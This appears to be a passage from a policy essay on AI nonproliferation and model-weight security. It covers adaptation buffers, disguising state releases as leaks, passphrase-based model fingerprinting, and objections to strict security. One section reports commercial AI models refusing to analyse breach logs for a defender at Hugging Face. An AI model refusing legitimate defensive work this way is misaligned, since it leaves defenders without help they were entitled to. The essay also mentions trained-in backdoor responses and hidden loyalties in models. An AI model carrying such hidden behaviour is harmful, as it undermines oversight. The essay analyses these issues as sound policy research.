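Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between limiting access to the best models and limiting access to a fixed ability. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so governments can concentrate on a few developers with enormous data centres. But reaching last year's level gets cheaper, and something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a novice make a biological weapon is a fixed ability, so it will spread even if the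 newest models don't.

She compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She is arguing against the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists indefinitely, which she thinks would be invasive and ineffective.

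Toner still wants governments to strengthen their defences during the delay before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. She supports modest measures to lengthen the buffer, and sees her position as close to that of people who want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models. Her argument is therefore mostly about what governments should expect from these duties. She says it doesn't apply to efforts to limit who can build the most advanced models.

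In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further. They estimate that restrictions can provide a few months' delay at most. They also consider restrictions brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them. In their view, governments would have to keep adding controls, such as licences for each new model, and the money would do more good if schools, hospitals and power companies spent it on better security.

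Part of Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate comes from open-weight models and widespread hosted access, both of which an agreement could restrict. The gap they describe results from both *r* and *d*. Nobody has seen how long outsiders would take without open releases to build on, so today's short gap is weak evidence that *d* is large. But they also expect rival states to match leading models within months by their own efforts, and if they are right, a release rule wouldn't change much.

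How much a few extra months help depends on the ability. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, and the defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview did. An extra 6.9 months would help much less in biology. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

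### Passing off a release as a leak

A government could evade a release rule that covers only deliberate transfers by disguising a release as a leak. If it wanted an ally to have a model, or wanted to undercut foreign competitors, it could have its laboratory post the weights from an anonymous account and then announce a leak, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. When miqu appeared, some people suspected Mistral of leaking its own model, and the public still has only the company's word that a customer's employee did it. One disguised release every two years on average would cut the wait from 24 months to 12, even if the parties had otherwise stopped every release, leak and theft.

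A duty to secure weights that applies regardless of intent would make this harder, because the party would have to answer for any loss. Other parties wouldn't need to prove that the government gave an order. They could ask for the access logs and check whether the laboratory had taken the agreed precautions.

This doesn't close the loophole completely. If the duty only requires precautions, a government could take all of them and still have a trusted employee post the file. The agreement could therefore attach a consequence to every public leak, whoever was at fault. For example, the laboratory might have to pause training until inspectors had found and fixed the weakness. Automatic penalties normally give states a reason to hide their failures, but a state can't hide weights that anyone can download. It could still hide a theft if the weights hadn't been published, so the parties could be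 more lenient about thefts that a state reports voluntarily.

The parties would also have to establish whose model had leaked. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then identify a copy by typing in the phrase, even when someone else is hosting it and the weights can't be inspected. A government that had disguised a release as a leak would have no reason to cooperate, so developers would have to deposit their phrases with the agreement's inspectors beforehand. Even then, the government could have the laboratory try to train the response out of the model before posting the file.

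Banerjee thinks a state that stole a model would be unlikely to publish it, because being identified as the thief would harm its diplomatic relations. Fear of exposure could also deter disguised releases, but only if other states had some chance of tracing them.

### Objections to strict security

#### Concentration of power

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may work with the best models. *How Should We Update on AI-Enabled Coups Post-Mythos?* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which helps important organisations prepare but lets a few people at the company choose which ones.

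Technology companies made the argument more broadly in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 235 signatories according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They wrote that a few closed models create single points of failure and that closed models can be breached. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from open models. The risk of breaches is as much a reason to protect closed models better as to publish more of them.

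The burden would fall hardest on poorer countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Governments elsewhere can download a small model and adapt it, but they can't realistically train their own. Gomes expects restrictions without an alternative to push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers.

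Most of these objections are to withholding models, which a release rule does far more than a security duty. If a company already keeps its weights private, protecting them from thieves takes nothing away from the public. The objections apply to security where tighter control favours having fewer laboratories, a case that Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers. A single project would have less to protect, but the paper tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power.

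Security can also protect against abuse of power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends protections strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from secretly using a version of the model without its safeguards or building hidden loyalties into it. It also recommends sharing the model's abilities among several independent institutions. An agreement could similarly require parties that secure their weights to offer hosted access to approved users in other countries, though this would make distillation harder to prevent.

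#### Slower research

Strict security also slows AI safety research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by an employee of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gives some examples. Researchers would wait for approval before running experiments and have fewer colleagues to discuss them with. They might not be able to export large amounts of data in case it revealed too much about the weights, which would especially hurt research into how models work internally. The post still considers this a minimal burden for a company developing technology that could cause extreme harm.

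Outside researchers would have the same difficulties, and less influence over the rules. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a compromise in which scientists can do safety research on the latest models and the public knows what the models can do, but terrorists can't get the weights. Hosted access is enough for much of this research, including some further training. Studies of a model's internal calculations need deeper access, such as a supervised environment at the developer's site, and developers may not want to admit their critics. An agreement that relied on this compromise would have to give outside researchers a right to access.

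#### Defenders without models

ORF Middle East, a think tank, uses the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to argue that open models should be the basis of cyber defence. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 log entries that OpenAI's models had left behind. It sent them to leading commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the models refused to read the logs because they were full of attack code. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which worked and kept stolen passwords in the logs from going to another company.

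Anthropic's more permissive Mythos 5 was available to only about 150 organisations, and Hugging Face wasn't one of them. Wider access would have helped in this case, but nobody can predict every future target, and few organisations in developing countries get this kind of access.

The refusals came from the commercial models' safeguards. Securing those models' weights wouldn't have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already published, but a release rule that kept GLM-5.2 private would have. Developers could serve defenders better by approving them quickly in an emergency, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its logs outside the company. Sealed hardware that let it run a closed model on its own premises would solve that problem, if engineers can make it secure.

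Microsoft and the other signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and wants developers to test this before release. Neither side has shown that its view holds generally. The answer probably differs between software and biology, just as the value of a delay does.

### What a thief with few chips gains

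Developers can get better answers from a model by using more computing power on each task, and a thief has to supply that power. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that this makes weights less valuable to steal. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much computing power per task improves performance about as much as using five times as much in training. A thief with only a hundredth of the developer's computing power per task would therefore get roughly the performance of a model trained with 25 times less computing power.

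Ord's strongest conclusion applies if training runs stop growing and developers use the extra computing power to run their models. Stolen weights would then be worth only the cost of an ordinary training run, which falls every year. If developers spend more on both training and running models, stolen weights keep more of their value.

The thief's loss also depends on the task. AISI's simulated network attacks were cheap to run, so a criminal group with a single server could try many, if slowly, and would need only one to succeed. The loss would be greater for a large research programme. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. A thief with a few servers could run only a tiny fraction of that number.

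A thief with few chips would also find it hard to make money from the model. Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could undercut OpenAI's prices, because it has too few chips and customers. Weights reveal a model's design but not much about how the company trained it, so they would do little to help the thief build a better one.

Waiting for computing to get cheaper wouldn't help a thief much either. According to figures that Gomes quotes, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that drop came from smaller and more efficient models, but a stolen file stays the same size. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which would halve the cost of running the stolen model in two years. By then, the thief could probably find a better model.

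The thief could instead sell the weights. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million, although open-weight models a couple of months behind would lower the price. The buyer may have plenty of chips, so the parties can't use the thief's own computing power to judge the damage from a theft.
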